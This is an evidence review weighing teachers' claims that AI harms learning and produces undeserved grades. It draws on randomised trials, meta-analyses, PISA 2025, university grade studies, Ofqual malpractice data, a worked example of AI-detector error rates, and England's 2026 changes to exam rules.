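The training figures best support the teachers' view that schools are not keeping up. Under a third of EU teachers had any AI training in 2024, and in 2025 at least three quarters of teachers using AI in English state schools had no formal training. The figures on school rules support that view less strongly, because about half of teachers in Germany and Britain report rules or a policy. National guidance is the only measure on which most school systems can show some progress, but it reveals little about what happens in classrooms. The AI Act is a poor measure of whether schools are coping, because it doesn't cover British schools or most of what students do at home.

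Missing rules can't explain all of the worry. Epson doesn't report how many German teachers were worried, but at most 43% lack clear school rules. If 80% were worried, as in the whole sample, at least 37% of German teachers would be worried despite having clear rules. That is about two in three of those with rules. Some may think the rules don't work, while others may be thinking of schools in general rather than their own.

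The word "faster" is the hardest part of the claim to check. The NEU's surveys found that AI use among British teachers rose by 23 points in a year, but there is no earlier figure for school policies to compare with. Policies could have been spreading just as quickly from a lower starting point. If the NEU repeats its question about policies in 2027, comparing the two results will show whether schools are catching up.

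## Whether using AI for schoolwork harms learning

Epson reports that 68% of the teachers it surveyed think using AI to complete schoolwork harms learning, 88% think students see AI as an easy way to avoid critical thinking, and 81% think students sometimes believe they no longer need to learn spelling or basic maths. Researchers have tested the first claim in randomised trials with thousands of students, and the results depend heavily on how the students used AI. There is much less evidence on the other two.

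### Performance and learning

In this research, performance means the quality of the work a student produces with AI, and learning means what the student can do later without it. A student's performance can improve enormously without any improvement in learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an extreme case, a trial in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program over ten sessions. During practice, the average student with an AI coding tool did better than roughly 95% of the comparison group. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the two groups scored about the same.

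Students may learn very little from practice that a machine does for them. To solve an equation, a student has to remember a rule, choose a first step and notice when it goes wrong, and this effort makes the next equation easier. A student who copies a chatbot's solution skips the effort but hands in a worksheet that is as good or better, so the teacher can't see who needs help. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* reports that the OECD calls this effort "productive struggle" and warns that replacing it may weaken deep understanding.

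Copying also weakens the incentive to learn that grades provide. Before AI, even a bored student who cared only about the mark had to read and write to get it, and learned something by doing so. In Contractor and Reyes's model of this, students learn from reading and writing, and put effort into both because they want to know the subject and produce a good essay.

If every quantity in the model is set to 1 for illustration, a student working without AI gains 5 units of knowledge, 2 from interest in the subject and 3 from wanting a good essay. If AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves it, and the 3 units disappear. AI can also make reading more productive by explaining difficult passages, but it would have to double what each unit of reading effort teaches to bring the student back to 5. In the model, the students most likely to hand the work over to AI are those who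 value learning least.

### An experiment in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known school trial and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up in detail.

The researchers worked with a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes, from grades 9 to 11, took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. Each session had three parts:

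1. The teacher went over a topic the class had already covered and solved one or more examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems.
3. They sat an exam without books, laptops or AI, in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised.

Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, but only the practice differed between the groups. One group had textbooks and notes but no AI. Another also had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, much like the ChatGPT of the time. A third had a chatbot built on the same model, with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Those instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes that teachers expected.

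| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores for the two chatbot groups are the no-AI average plus the researchers' estimated effect. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. The 17% drop is only 5.4 marks out of 100, because the exam was hard and the no-AI group averaged just 32. Students with the hint-giving chatbot did 127% better in practice but scored almost the same in the exam as students without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't measurably improve learning.

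The plain chatbot was also right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 maths practice problems. But the researchers infer that students did worse in the exam mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" and did not work through the problems themselves. If the main cause were that its mistakes had misled them, students should have done worst in the exam on the types of problem it most often got wrong. Its errors of logic, by far the more common kind, greatly lowered practice scores but made little difference in the exam.

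The students with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less than the others, and those with the hint-giving one thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A school therefore can't find out whether AI is helping by asking its students.

The study covered one school and four sessions, with an exam immediately after each, so it doesn't show what a year of chatbot homework would do. The two chatbots also differed in more than one way, since the better one had the right answers and gave hints instead of revealing them. The no-AI group had no laptops, which can be distracting, but distraction can't explain much of the harm because the students who got hints had laptops too. Chatbots have become far more accurate at school maths since 2023. A student who copies from one today would probably get a higher practice score than the Turkish students did, but there is little reason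 to expect the student to learn more.

### Trials with better results

Contractor and Reyes compare their trial with 14 others, all of which tested students while they had no access to AI. Besides the Turkish experiment, three of these involved secondary school students: one by Google's LearnLM Team in Sierra Leone, one by De Simone and colleagues in Nigeria, and a pair of experiments by Dai and colleagues in China.

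The effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a modest but worthwhile gain.

| Where | Students | How they used AI | Effect on tests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,423, in grades 7 and 8 | Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their weekly maths lessons, for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Nigeria | 759 | English practice with Microsoft Copilot after school, guided by teachers | +0.24 in English skills, +0.21 on the school's regular exam |
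| China | 349 | Hints and feedback from AI on physics, over five weeks | Between +0.03 and +0.21, all small enough to be chance |
| Turkey, plain chatbot | 839 in the whole trial | Maths practice in four sessions | −0.19 |
| Turkey, chatbot that gives hints | The same trial | The same sessions | −0.01 |

In both clear successes, students worked under a teacher's direction, in lessons or in a supervised club, which may have mattered as much as the software. The Nigerian sessions were also outside school hours, so extra practice time may explain part of the gain. Google makes Gemini, so it had an interest in the Sierra Leone result, but the random assignment of 48 classes makes that result hard to dismiss.

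*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a small trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools that used Eedi's maths platform. After chat sessions with an AI model designed for teaching, students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% after sessions with human tutors alone. Everyone in this comparison had a tutor of some kind, so it doesn't show how much the AI adds to ordinary homework. The companies described the trial as exploratory.

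A British secondary head teacher may find *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) more useful. It covers randomised trials in GCSE biology, chemistry and physics that compare an AI tutor called Medly with students' usual revision. The researchers note that there is still relatively little evidence on AI that follows a particular science curriculum under ordinary school conditions.

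All of these tools involved some teaching design or supervision. Contractor and Reyes instead tested an ordinary ChatGPT account on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. About half, chosen at random, could use AI.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead on an unannounced second test. That smaller lead is less certain, because even if AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 15. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but on the first, students in the AI group did so more often than the others.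 Excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect on the first test from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations.

An ordinary chatbot seems to have helped these students, but they had a fixed amount of time and nothing else to do with it. A 16-year-old who uses a chatbot to finish homework in five minutes can go out instead of studying. Contractor and Reyes make this point themselves and don't claim that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

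They also cite Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who studied secondary students in China and found that AI users scored lower on exams. The loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored the same.

### What the meta-analyses add

In their meta-analysis, Contractor and Reyes combine the results of the 14 trials into one average, a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29. This goes against a blanket claim that AI harms learning. But nine of the 14 trials were with university students or medical trainees, who are older than school students and have chosen their subject.

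Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, found a much larger gain in maths, 0.52. Their meta-analysis is a "living" one, which they update every two months, and the November 2026 version covers 37 studies and 6,061 participants. Several of its more detailed results are less encouraging for schools:

- In secondary education, the average gain was 0.33, compared with 0.83 in primary education and below.
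- It was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons but only 0.09 when it replaced the teacher.
- When no teacher was involved, with or without AI, it was 0.21, and the likely range included zero.
- Only three of the 37 studies tested students again after a delay.

A student working at home with a chatbot has no teacher present, so the 0.21 figure is probably the best guide to the situation in Epson's 68% claim. It is much lower than the headline average and may not reflect any gain.

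Critics of this research also object that many studies test students while they can still use AI, which measures performance rather than learning. For example, a meta-analysis that used the practice scores from the programming trial would record a gain of 1.67 standard deviations, while one that used the test immediately afterwards would record a loss of 0.05. Contractor and Reyes excluded any result that students achieved while they could use AI. The inclusion criteria in *LLAMA LIMA* require a measure of maths performance but don't require students to work without AI, so part of its larger average may reflect what the software can do.

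Other meta-analyses have had worse problems. Strohmaier and colleagues recount what happened to a 2025 paper by Wang and Fan that reported large benefits from ChatGPT. Six days after it appeared, other researchers published a reanalysis that found substantial publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to get published more often. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026, after it had been widely cited. In an audit published the same year, O'Neill found serious faults in all 14 of the peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education that he examined.

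A head teacher who hears that "research shows" AI improves learning should ask whether the students could use AI during the test, because the size of the gain means very little without that information.

### PISA 2025

PISA is the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds in science, maths and reading. According to the OECD (2026), 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025, and the results came out in September 2026, around the same time as Epson's.

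The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) gave the starkest comparison. Students who never or almost never used AI to draft written assignments scored 509 in science, while those who used it this way every day or almost every day scored 481. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so the 28-point gap is about 0.28 standard deviations, which is larger than the loss in the Turkish experiment.

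The full analysis, in the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, is more mixed. Students who didn't use AI for summarising texts, researching a new topic or drafting generally did better than those who did. But for summarising and research, moderate users outscored both those who hardly used AI and those who used it almost daily. In the broader category of using AI "to help me learn", weekly users scored about the same as non-users of similar family background.

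These are correlations, and at least three explanations could produce them:

- AI does some of the students' thinking for them, and they learn less.
- Students who already struggle turn to AI more often, so their low scores came first.
- Something else, such as a lack of interest in school, leads both to more AI use and to lower scores.

PISA measured AI use and science scores at one point in time, so it can't show which came first. A trial avoids this problem by assigning AI to students at random, which makes the groups alike in interest and ability at the start.

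Family wealth probably doesn't explain the gap between users and non-users. Students who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer homes, and poorer students usually score lower, so the difference in wealth would hide some of the gap. The 28-point gap also calls for caution because it is in science, while the students were using AI to draft writing assignments. Some of those assignments would have been for science, but most science homework isn't an essay, so a gap this large suggests that the heaviest users also differ from their classmates in other ways.

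The long decline in test scores doesn't show whether AI harms learning either. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that average scores across OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in maths between 2015 and 2025. But ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, so it can't have caused the earlier part of the decline. The average science score, which had been falling for years, held steady between 2022 and 2025 as chatbots spread. Over the same three years, though, the share of students with low scores in all three subjects rose from 16% to about 20%. AI may have contributed to that rise, but so may many other things.

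The OECD also asked whether students had lessons in which they judged the quality of AI's answers, and about six in ten had. Among them, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher than non-users. This is weak support for AI literacy lessons, because richer students were more likely to get them, and once the OECD accounted for social background, it found no link on average between having them and scoring higher.

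### "Friend or foe?"

The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) reviews scientific evidence and international studies on generative AI in education. Its main conclusion is that the effect on learning depends on how students use AI. They tend to learn more when they engage with its answers and add their own understanding, and less when they accept them without question. The Commission also finds that AI tools designed for education generally lead to better learning than general-purpose ones, which fits the difference between the two chatbots in Turkey.

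The Commission adds that PISA 2025 has confirmed its conclusion about use. That is too strong, because the OECD itself warns against inferring cause and effect from those figures. The trials are better evidence for the conclusion. The paper is still a fair summary for an official who has time for only one document, and neither "friend" nor "foe" would accurately answer the question in its title.

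### Critical thinking

Most trials test whether students know a subject or can solve its problems. They rarely test critical thinking, such as judging whether a source is reliable or an argument is sound. A student can do badly in a maths exam after relying on a chatbot without having become worse at critical thinking.

One of the few relevant measurements comes from the Middlebury undergraduates. A week after the first session, they wrote another essay without AI, with instructions to analyse relationships between ideas and support their argument with specific evidence. Graders who did not know which students had been allowed AI in the first session scored that group 0.35 standard deviations higher for use of evidence. So 35 minutes with a chatbot did not damage this part of critical thinking, and may have improved it by giving students more material for their arguments. But the teachers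 are worried about habits that build up over years, which a one-week study cannot test.

A more worrying result comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which found that people who had help from AI persisted less and did worse on their own. Persistence is different from critical thinking, but students need it to work through a difficult argument. According to Contractor and Reyes, participants in Liu and colleagues' study who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher without AI than those who asked for answers.

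Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research, concludes that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance or safeguards. It also describes impaired memory in people who depend too much on chatbots. Microsoft sells AI to schools, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm, although a warning about general-purpose tools would help it sell its own educational ones.

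Some of the strongest warnings go further than the data. FutureEd, an American education think tank, covered *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on maths students. Discussing the paper in that article, Rismanchian feared that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. This worry is reasonable, but it is a guess, because the study didn't cover those subjects. The Commission is similarly careful, saying only that relying too much on AI *could* affect how critical thinking develops.

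Epson's 88% is about how students see AI, but researchers have also recorded what students ask it to do. In Turkey, the most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer, which is more or less what the teachers described. But among the Middlebury students who used AI, 61% only worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, 9% only had it do the work, and 27% did both. These students were at a selective college, worked in a supervised room, and could win money for knowing the subject, so they probably behaved better than Year 11 students doing homework.

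Students may also understate how much AI writes for them. In the Middlebury chat logs, 29% of the students who were allowed AI asked it to draft text, but only 17% of them said so afterwards. In PISA, students reported using AI "to help me learn" more often than for summarising, research or drafting, though some may have described their use too favourably.

### Spelling and basic maths

None of the trials described here was designed to test whether students stop learning to spell or calculate because AI can do it for them. The 81% claim is about attitudes, so a better exam score after AI tutoring wouldn't disprove it. A direct test would have to follow young children for a year or more and record both what they think is worth learning and how well they spell and calculate without help.

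Strohmaier and colleagues provide the closest evidence on basic maths. Ten of their studies covered number and operations, which includes arithmetic, and the average gain was 0.60 standard deviations. This suggests that children can learn basic maths from lessons that use AI. But researchers or teachers designed those lessons to teach arithmetic, and the children had to take part, so the results don't show what happens when children see no point in learning times tables.

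There is even less evidence about spelling. The Middlebury students who had been allowed to use AI wrote slightly more clearly without it a week later, but they were adults who could already spell. The Nigerian students improved their English, but they had a teacher's guidance and were in a programme designed to improve it.

PISA offers a small reason to doubt that AI generally makes students stop wanting to learn. The OECD found that motivation to learn was generally highest among students who used AI weekly, with similar levels among some groups of non-users. However, the OECD didn't ask about spelling or arithmetic specifically, and motivated students may be more likely to try new software.

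A primary school that has kept its spelling and arithmetic results from before 2023 could investigate this by giving the same tests to this year's pupils. Lower scores wouldn't prove that AI caused the drop, especially as the pandemic disrupted schooling in those years, but similar scores would suggest that the attitude teachers have noticed hasn't yet done much harm.

### When the teachers are right

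Teachers who say AI harms learning are most likely to be right when students have AI do the work and don't spend the time saved on studying. In the Middlebury trial, students who used AI only to do the work for them produced first essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, working without AI, they did no better than the others and possibly slightly worse. That matches what many teachers describe, but the group contained only about six students, and they had chosen to use AI this way, so they might have learned less anyway.

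Randomised comparisons are more convincing because the researchers decide how students use the tool. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor while others used the same tool freely. In four of them, the steered students did better on later tests, with gains ranging from about 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The gain for the Turkish hint-giving chatbot was 0.18. These comparisons show that some ways of using AI are better than others, but not that the better ways beat having no AI. In Turkey, students who used the hint-giving chatbot did no better than those without AI.

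Teachers are therefore wrong to expect harm whenever a student uses a chatbot. A student is still doing the work if she tries a problem, asks for a hint and tries again, or if she asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and then writes her own paragraph about it. The results from Sierra Leone and Nigeria suggest that, with a teacher in charge, students can learn more this way than without AI.

Whether the 68% figure is right about a particular school depends on which kind of use is more common there, which neither Epson nor the trials measured. Teachers could get a rough idea by setting a short in-class task that needs the same method as homework from a week earlier. If students who handed in excellent homework can't begin the task, AI or someone else probably did the homework for them.

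Telling students to use AI responsibly may not be enough. Franco and colleagues (2026) gave students at the University of Nottingham brief written advice on using ChatGPT to learn. The students pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not rise. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had secondary students take notes while they used AI to understand a text, and those students later scored 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations higher than students who used AI without taking notes. The gain is small, but a teacher can add note-taking to an assignment without buying anything.

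## Whether AI is producing undeserved grades

In Epson's survey, 72% of teachers believed that students "may be getting grades they're not entitled to" because of AI. This certainly happens to some extent. *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), a report by the exams regulator Ofqual, says that exam boards in England penalised about 100 cases of plagiarism involving AI in summer 2025. Ofqual can't say how many students weren't caught, and the 72% figure doesn't measure that either.

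A grade is supposed to show what a student can do, so it misleads when a student gets help that the rules don't allow and the teacher marks the result as the student's own. A student who uses AI as the teacher allows has still earned the grade, for example by finding sources with a chatbot when the teacher marks only the argument. Teachers' own use of AI can also distort grades. In Germany, 7% of teachers told Bitkom they had awarded grades using AI without checking them. Epson's wording covers those grades too, though most respondents were probably thinking of students' use of AI.

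How much a chatbot raises a student's final mark depends on how much the work counts. Suppose it raises an essay's mark from 60 to 80. The final mark goes up by 4 points if the essay counts for 20% of it, and by 10 if the essay counts for half. But a student who relied on the chatbot may do worse in the exam. In the Turkish maths trial, students with the plain chatbot gained 13.7 marks in practice and lost 5.4 in the exam. With those figures, relying on the chatbot would raise a student's overall mark only if practice counted for more than about 28% of it (5.4 divided by 13.7 + 5.4).

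### How much unsupervised work counts

The weights below are for qualifications that students usually take at the end of school, except for the GCSE, which they take at about 16.

| Country | Qualification | Final exams | Coursework or school marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (England) | GCSE English | 100% | None |
| UK (England) | A-level English and history | 80% | 20% |
| UK (Scotland) | Higher English | 70% | 30% |
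| Poland | Matura | 100% | None |
| France | Baccalauréat | 60% | 40% |
| Italy | Maturità | 60% | 40% |
| Germany | Abitur | One third | Two thirds |

*International approaches to the assessment of writing in the age of AI* (Mackinnon, 2026), a comparison for Scotland's exam body, gives the English GCSE and A-level English weights. *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss* (Booth) gives the same 20% for A-level history. The Scottish figure comes from a Kirkwall Grammar School handout, and the others are the usual weights under national rules.

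Germany looks the most exposed but may be less so than it appears, because much of the two thirds comes from tests that students write in class and from what they say in lessons. French and Italian school marks also include many class tests. A-level coursework in England counts for much less, but students write most of it unsupervised, and in English as a subject it is 2,500 to 3,500 words long. So a German student may have no more to gain from a chatbot than a student in England. No figures have turned up for the share of marks in each country that comes from unsupervised work, but a head teacher could work it out for their own school from teachers' mark books.

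### Grades before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on scale comes from universities, because no comparable study of school grades has turned up for any of the six countries.

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, followed 319 courses at a large Texas university from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses with a lot of writing and coding, which AI does well, than in courses with little of either.

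That figure is the estimated difference between a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks and one with none. Writing and coding made up 24% of the tasks in the average course, so the estimate comes to about three extra A grades per 100 students.

Chirikov also has good evidence that the higher grades weren't due to better learning. The effect was about 18 points in courses where homework counted for more than 30% of the grade, and about 2 points in the rest, which could easily be chance. There was no such rise in courses with many oral presentations, where a chatbot is less useful. If AI had helped students learn more, their grades should have risen in exams as well as in homework.

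Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found no reliable effect of AI on grades at a university in the American Midwest. They compared courses by how much of the grade came from unsupervised work, and could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, which is less than half the difference between a B− and a B. They also found no sign that students' test scores from before university had become worse predictors of grades in courses with more unsupervised work, as they should have if weak students were using AI to overtake strong ones.

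The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. Chirikov estimates that average grades rose by 0.12 points, and Zumel Dumlao and colleagues accept that most of the differences between their results and his could be due to chance. They also describe a study by Hausman and colleagues at an Israeli university, which found that grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 marks out of 100 in courses that relied on take-home work. The gains in Israel were largest among weaker students, while those in Texas were at the top of the scale.

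A small average rise in grades can hide large gains for a few students. Lecturers may also have limited the rise by changing their courses. At the Midwestern university, they have been moving back towards supervised assessment since the pandemic, although the typical course still has more unsupervised work than before it.

### Comparing homework with exams

Another approach is to compare students' unsupervised homework with their supervised exams. *Argus* (2026) describes a tool that gives university homework a suspicion score based on signs of AI use. In spring 2020, before ChatGPT, students with higher suspicion scores did slightly better in exams, if anything. By spring 2026, they did clearly worse. The correlation between suspicion scores and exam results was about −0.52 for both midterms and −0.31 for the final (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Students with the lowest suspicion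 scores averaged 73.6% in exams, while those with scores above 50 averaged 42.5%.

As with the PISA results, this doesn't prove that AI caused the low marks. But the cause matters less for grades, because if those students got good homework marks, those marks overstated what they knew.

The most extreme figures come from a single class. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses the scores of 59 students after a widely publicised episode. On the midterm, 54 scored above 90, and 23 got full marks. On the final, the same students' scores ranged from zero to 95 and fell by an average of 47 points. Midterm scores were almost useless for predicting final scores (the correlation was 0.06).

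A harder final would lower everyone's marks, but the best students would normally still come out near the top, so the loss of that ranking is more suspicious than the drop in marks. It is still evidence only about the class as a whole, because any one student may have been ill or revised the wrong topics.

Schools can run the same check with two measures from *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025): the gap between each student's homework and exam marks, and how similarly the two sets of marks rank students. A school with marks from before 2023 could see whether its homework marks have become a worse guide to exam results.

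Scotland provides a little evidence from schools. Since 2024–25, students have had to write the first draft of their English portfolio under a teacher's supervision. If AI had been writing a large share of portfolios, marks should have fallen after the change, but SQA (2025), the exam body at the time, reported that it "did not affect performance" in Higher English. Students still finish the piece without supervision, so some may have used AI at that stage.

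The 72% are therefore right that some students get grades they haven't earned. The university studies suggest that the effect on average grades is small and largest where homework counts most. None of them shows how large the effect is in European schools.

### Why official figures miss most cases

Ofqual recorded 100 AI malpractice cases among students in England in summer 2025, up from 85 the year before. These made up only 2% of all student malpractice cases, while mobile phones featured in 2,225. About 1.38 million students took GCSEs, AS and A levels that summer, so there was roughly one AI case for every 14,000 students.

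The true number must be much higher. For a case to count, a teacher or examiner has to notice something, decide the evidence is strong enough and report it. The exam board then has to investigate and issue a penalty. Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) confirms that the figures leave out cases without a penalty and those still open in mid-November. The figures also exclude ordinary homework, and many GCSE students have little or no coursework to cheat on.

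The count could also rise because teachers get better at catching students. Exam boards have recorded AI cases separately only since 2024, so there are no earlier figures. Over the single year available, plagiarism without AI appears to have halved, from about 70 cases to about 35. That fits with students switching from copying websites to using chatbots, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

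Vocational courses produce more known cases than GCSEs and A levels, so officials who look only at those exams will miss most of the known cases. FE Week (2026), a newspaper for further education, reports that 320 of 420 plagiarism cases in one group of vocational qualifications involved AI. It also reports another 50 AI cases in functional skills courses, which teach basic English, maths and digital skills.

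### Spotting AI-written work

In *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, says teachers look for signs of AI use such as an unfamiliar writing style, a sudden improvement in quality and essays that are much longer than expected. He says that checking for these adds to teachers' workload, and that deciding when to report a student is difficult.

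These signs are useful only to a teacher who knows how the student normally writes, and an honest student who has worked hard may show all three. Teachers and markers struggled to spot AI writing in two studies, even though the chatbots tested wrote less well than today's. *Do Teachers Spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that neither trainee nor experienced teachers could reliably tell ChatGPT's texts from students' essays, and that both groups were overconfident. At the University of Reading, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to take-home exams, and markers failed to flag 94% of them.

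According to Ofqual (2025), exam boards use detection software as well as moderation. A detector scores an essay on patterns that are more common in AI writing than in human writing, and flags it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI-written essays but also flags more essays that students wrote themselves.

Suppose a school runs 200 essays through an AI detector, and AI wrote 60 of them. The detector flags 80% of those 60, and wrongly flags 5% of the 140 essays that students wrote themselves.

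| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Honest | 7 | 133 | 140 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

Of the 55 flagged essays, 7 were written without AI, or about one in eight, so a 5% error rate doesn't mean that a flagged student is 95% likely to be guilty. If the school punished everyone the tool flagged, it would punish seven innocent students and miss 12 who had used AI.

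The result also depends on how common cheating is. If AI had written only 20 of the 200 essays, the same tool would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 180, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. A detector is therefore least reliable as evidence against a student when hardly anyone in the class cheats.

The best tools now do much better than this invented one. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and found that the best had rates close to zero for both kinds of error. Their texts included news articles and reviews, so the rates for teenagers' essays could differ. Even with a false alarm rate of only 0.5%, a school that checks 20,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

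A flag is a reason to talk to the student, look at earlier drafts and compare the essay with something written in class. It shouldn't be the only evidence, especially when the penalty is severe. Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) reports that students in England who use AI for coursework without declaring it could lose the whole GCSE or A level.

### What schools are doing instead

Many teachers have changed their assignments so that there is less AI use to detect. In the Ipsos poll, about four in ten American teachers said they now require more handwritten work, and a similar share said they require more work in class. Michele Naber, the Californian biology teacher, has moved all her lab work into the classroom and made homework count for far less, according to Michigan Public. She also used to give extra credit for beach clean-ups if students sent a photo as proof, but stopped when her son showed her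 how easily AI could fake one.

Work in class takes time away from teaching. If a class has three lessons a week, an essay every fortnight takes up a sixth of them. Students also can't show in 45 minutes that they can research a question over several weeks, and slow writers are at a disadvantage. Handwriting does little to prevent cheating unless a teacher is watching.

Asking students about their work is a good check because, as Mackinnon points out, students who didn't write an essay will probably struggle to discuss it. New GCSEs in Wales link written work to a spoken task. But spending five minutes with each student in a class of 30 takes two and a half hours, and a shy student may do badly on work that is entirely their own. Teachers could save time by questioning a few students chosen at random for each assignment, as well as anyone whose work looks out of character.

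Teachers can also look at drafts, or give marks for them. Scotland introduced its supervised first drafts after English teachers said it could be hard to verify students' work, according to Qualifications Scotland's *English writing assessment research*. Teachers can then compare the draft with the finished piece. Students have up to four hours for the draft, and Kirkwall Grammar School gives them three opportunities to complete one, so the method takes considerable lesson time. It is also weaker when a student improves a lot between draft and final version, as drafting is meant to help them do. Hill's (2026) *Evaluation of the changes to English writing assessment* covers the benefits and difficulties for schools considering the method.

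The easiest option is to permit some AI use and require students to declare it. A-level coursework in England already allows this, provided that teachers guide the use and students reference it. But this depends on students being honest. Even at Middlebury, where the researchers allowed AI, some students who had it draft text didn't admit it. Students who could lose a qualification have more reason to hide it. The teacher also has to decide how much credit a student deserves for a paragraph that AI improved.

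### Changes to exam rules in 2026

England has moved furthest towards changing its rules this year. In March, Bauckham wrote to the exam boards about AI misuse in coursework. In April, he told Booth that scrapping written coursework could "never be off the table", though he also suggested more teacher checks during the work and fuller footnotes. In July, he warned that written coursework would face "far more scrutiny" in the reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

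In its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), dated 18 November, Ofqual says it will soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and all three A-level English subjects, and may do the same elsewhere. On 30 November, Ofqual (2026) opened a consultation on how to assess the new GCSEs that schools will teach from September 2029.

None of this has changed a grade yet. Students can cheat in exams too, and the November letter also asks boards what they are doing about wearable technology, such as smart glasses. Boards must have training for invigilators and other staff in place by summer 2027.

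Abolishing the A-level essay would remove most of the opportunity to use AI in those subjects, but also the only part of the grade for which students spend weeks developing an argument. Checks by teachers would keep the essay but create more work for the people who mark it. Schools will be able to compare the two options properly if Ofqual's proposals include an estimate of that extra time.
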